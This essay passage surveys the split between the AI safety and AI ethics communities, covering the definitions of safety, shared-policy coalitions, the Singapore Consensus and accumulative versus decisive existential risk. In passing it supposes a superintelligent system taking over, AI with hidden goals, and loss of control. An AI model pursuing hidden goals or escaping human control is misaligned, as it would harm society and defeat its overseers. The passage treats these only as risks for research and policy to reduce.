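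The divide is real, but 83.1% probably overstates it. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so writing a paper about jailbreaks together makes both people count as more "safety", and some of the sorting comes from this method. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The study's claim that contact between the camps depends on a few well-connected people is weaker still. The top 1% of authors sat on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps, but they sat on 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels, so most of that concentration is normal for a network of this shape.

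The study measured co-authorship, not citations, so researchers in each camp may still read the other's work. Their subjects also overlap. Roytburg and Miller place transparency under ethics and interpretability under safety, although both deal with opaque models. They also describe engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusion in AI ethics can be too vague to build into a model. For example, an engineer can test whether refusal rates differ between districts, but needs someone to say which differences are unjust.

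### What "safety" covers

Experts disagree partly about what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm caused by AI systems. Auditing our bank's loan model would then be safety research. They note that this conflicts with how many people in the field use the term, which is often to mean catastrophic risks from future systems. They prefer the broad definition because it makes people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

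Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the narrower sense of AI safety back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate us. On that view, the danger comes from AI itself, whatever people use it for, whereas privacy regulators deal mostly with how people use it.

No experiment can show which definition of "AI safety" is correct, but the choice affects funding. If a foundation offers $10 million for AI safety, a team that audits lenders can apply only if the definition covers its work. The drawback of a broad definition is that a government could announce large spending on safety that included nothing on loss of control. The simplest remedy is for funders and ministers to name the harms they mean.

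### Shared policies without shared reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in *Bridging the gap* (2021) that experts who disagree about values or long-term odds may still agree about what to do. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons and leave the deeper question open. One person might want companies to report AI incidents because the reports would reveal discrimination, and another because they would reveal early signs of loss of control. A legislature can require such reports without deciding which of them is right.

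Stix and Maas proposed this approach to researchers with near-term concerns and those with long-term ones, but did not negotiate an agreement between the two groups. The best example since then came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opponents of the ban included child-safety campaigners, civil-rights groups, state attorneys general from both parties and organisations worried about catastrophic risk. They did what the paper recommends, though nothing suggests that they got the idea from it.

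It was also an easy case, because everyone in the coalition wanted to stop the same thing. Shared policies are harder to keep when somebody offers one side what it wants. The draft Great American AI Act does this by combining duties on catastrophic risk with limits on state laws. Supporters' different reasons for joining the coalition would then matter again, because those who cared only about catastrophic risk might accept the offer, while those who cared only about bias might not.

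### A broader field, and a slower catastrophe

In *AI safety for everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh tried to reduce the conflict by showing that it rests on too narrow a picture of AI safety research. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found much practical work on current systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability. They argue that tying AI safety to existential risk can exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist useful safeguards.

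The review is good evidence that much safety research doesn't depend on a belief that AI could cause extinction. It is weaker evidence of what the field's most influential members care about, because they publish many of their arguments on forums and company websites, which a review of mostly peer-reviewed papers would largely miss. The review recommends a broader view of the field rather than a particular programme, and no government or funder appears to have changed policy because of it.

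In a separate paper, *Two types of AI existential risk*, Kasirzadeh tries to connect the two sides' worries. She uses "decisive risk" for the usual scenario, in which a superintelligent system takes over fairly suddenly. Her alternative is "accumulative risk", in which smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure systems, mass surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption build up and make one another harder to fix. Eventually, a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

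For example, suppose a cyberattack cuts off a country's electricity for two weeks. In a healthy society, officials tell people where to find clean water, and most believe them. If years of deepfakes have taught people to ignore official messages, and automation has left many without savings, the same attack could kill far more people and bring down the government, without any single AI system having planned the collapse.

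If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who works on privacy or false information is also reducing existential risk, and the two camps have less reason to disagree. Her account resembles the description of passive loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also requires no sudden takeover. The main difficulty with her account is the last step, from serious damage to irreparable damage. Smaller harms can also make a society stronger, as when a scandal leads to better rules. Researchers could test parts of the account by measuring whether trust or the ability to recover from shocks is falling, but they can't observe the final collapse in advance.

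The theory also doesn't specify how much each smaller harm contributes. A biased credit model could be one of many pressures that weaken a society, or a serious injustice with almost no bearing on humanity's survival. Kasirzadeh offers a way for the camps to understand each other, but no organisation has adopted it as a joint plan.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is an agreement that came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They included researchers from American and Chinese institutions, leading AI companies and government safety institutes. The document, published that May, divides research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment, for example by monitoring them and stepping in when they misbehave.

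Competitors could agree on this list because many of the results would help all of them. Rival AI companies all gain from a reliable test for hidden goals, just as rival airlines gain from knowing why another airline's aircraft crashed. The participants did not have to agree about how likely extinction was, which is the kind of compromise Stix and Maas had in mind.

The agreement covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, so it did more to connect rival countries and companies than to reconcile safety researchers with people who work on discrimination or privacy law. It listed what researchers should study but did not set how much funding each subject should get, and it was not binding on any government. Government institutes tested models together afterwards, but they had begun doing so in November 2024, before the conference, so little of that work can be credited to the agreement.

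Roytburg and Miller suggest two measures that would require joint work. One is a benchmark that a model could pass only by both resisting jailbreaks and treating groups fairly, so a developer couldn't improve one score by worsening the other. The other is for conferences to create tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. A conference could try this within a year, and researchers could then check whether more papers spanned both fields.

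### Where the camps stood in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, the disagreement was no longer simply between safety and ethics. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. The people pictured with the article include Timnit Gebru, Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the White House adviser David Sacks and the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon. Sacks and Bannon both come from President Trump's movement, but Sacks supported overriding state AI laws and Bannon campaigned against it. In October 2025, Bannon and Hinton both signed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

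Some of the researchers had moved closer on particular policies. Narayanan and Christiano still disagreed enormously about how likely disaster was, but both were open to limits on AI research. Narayanan was open to limiting research on fully automated self-improvement, and Christiano was open to limiting research on better training algorithms.

Critics such as Sinha and Ball, who object to the talk of extinction itself, shifted less. A new finding about self-improvement would not address their objection, which is partly about who holds power over AI now. Independent audits might address some of it, since a company that must open its records to outsiders has less control over what the public hears about its systems. But the critics would want those auditors to look for discrimination and misuse of personal data as well as loss of control, which the White House's audit deadlines don't require.
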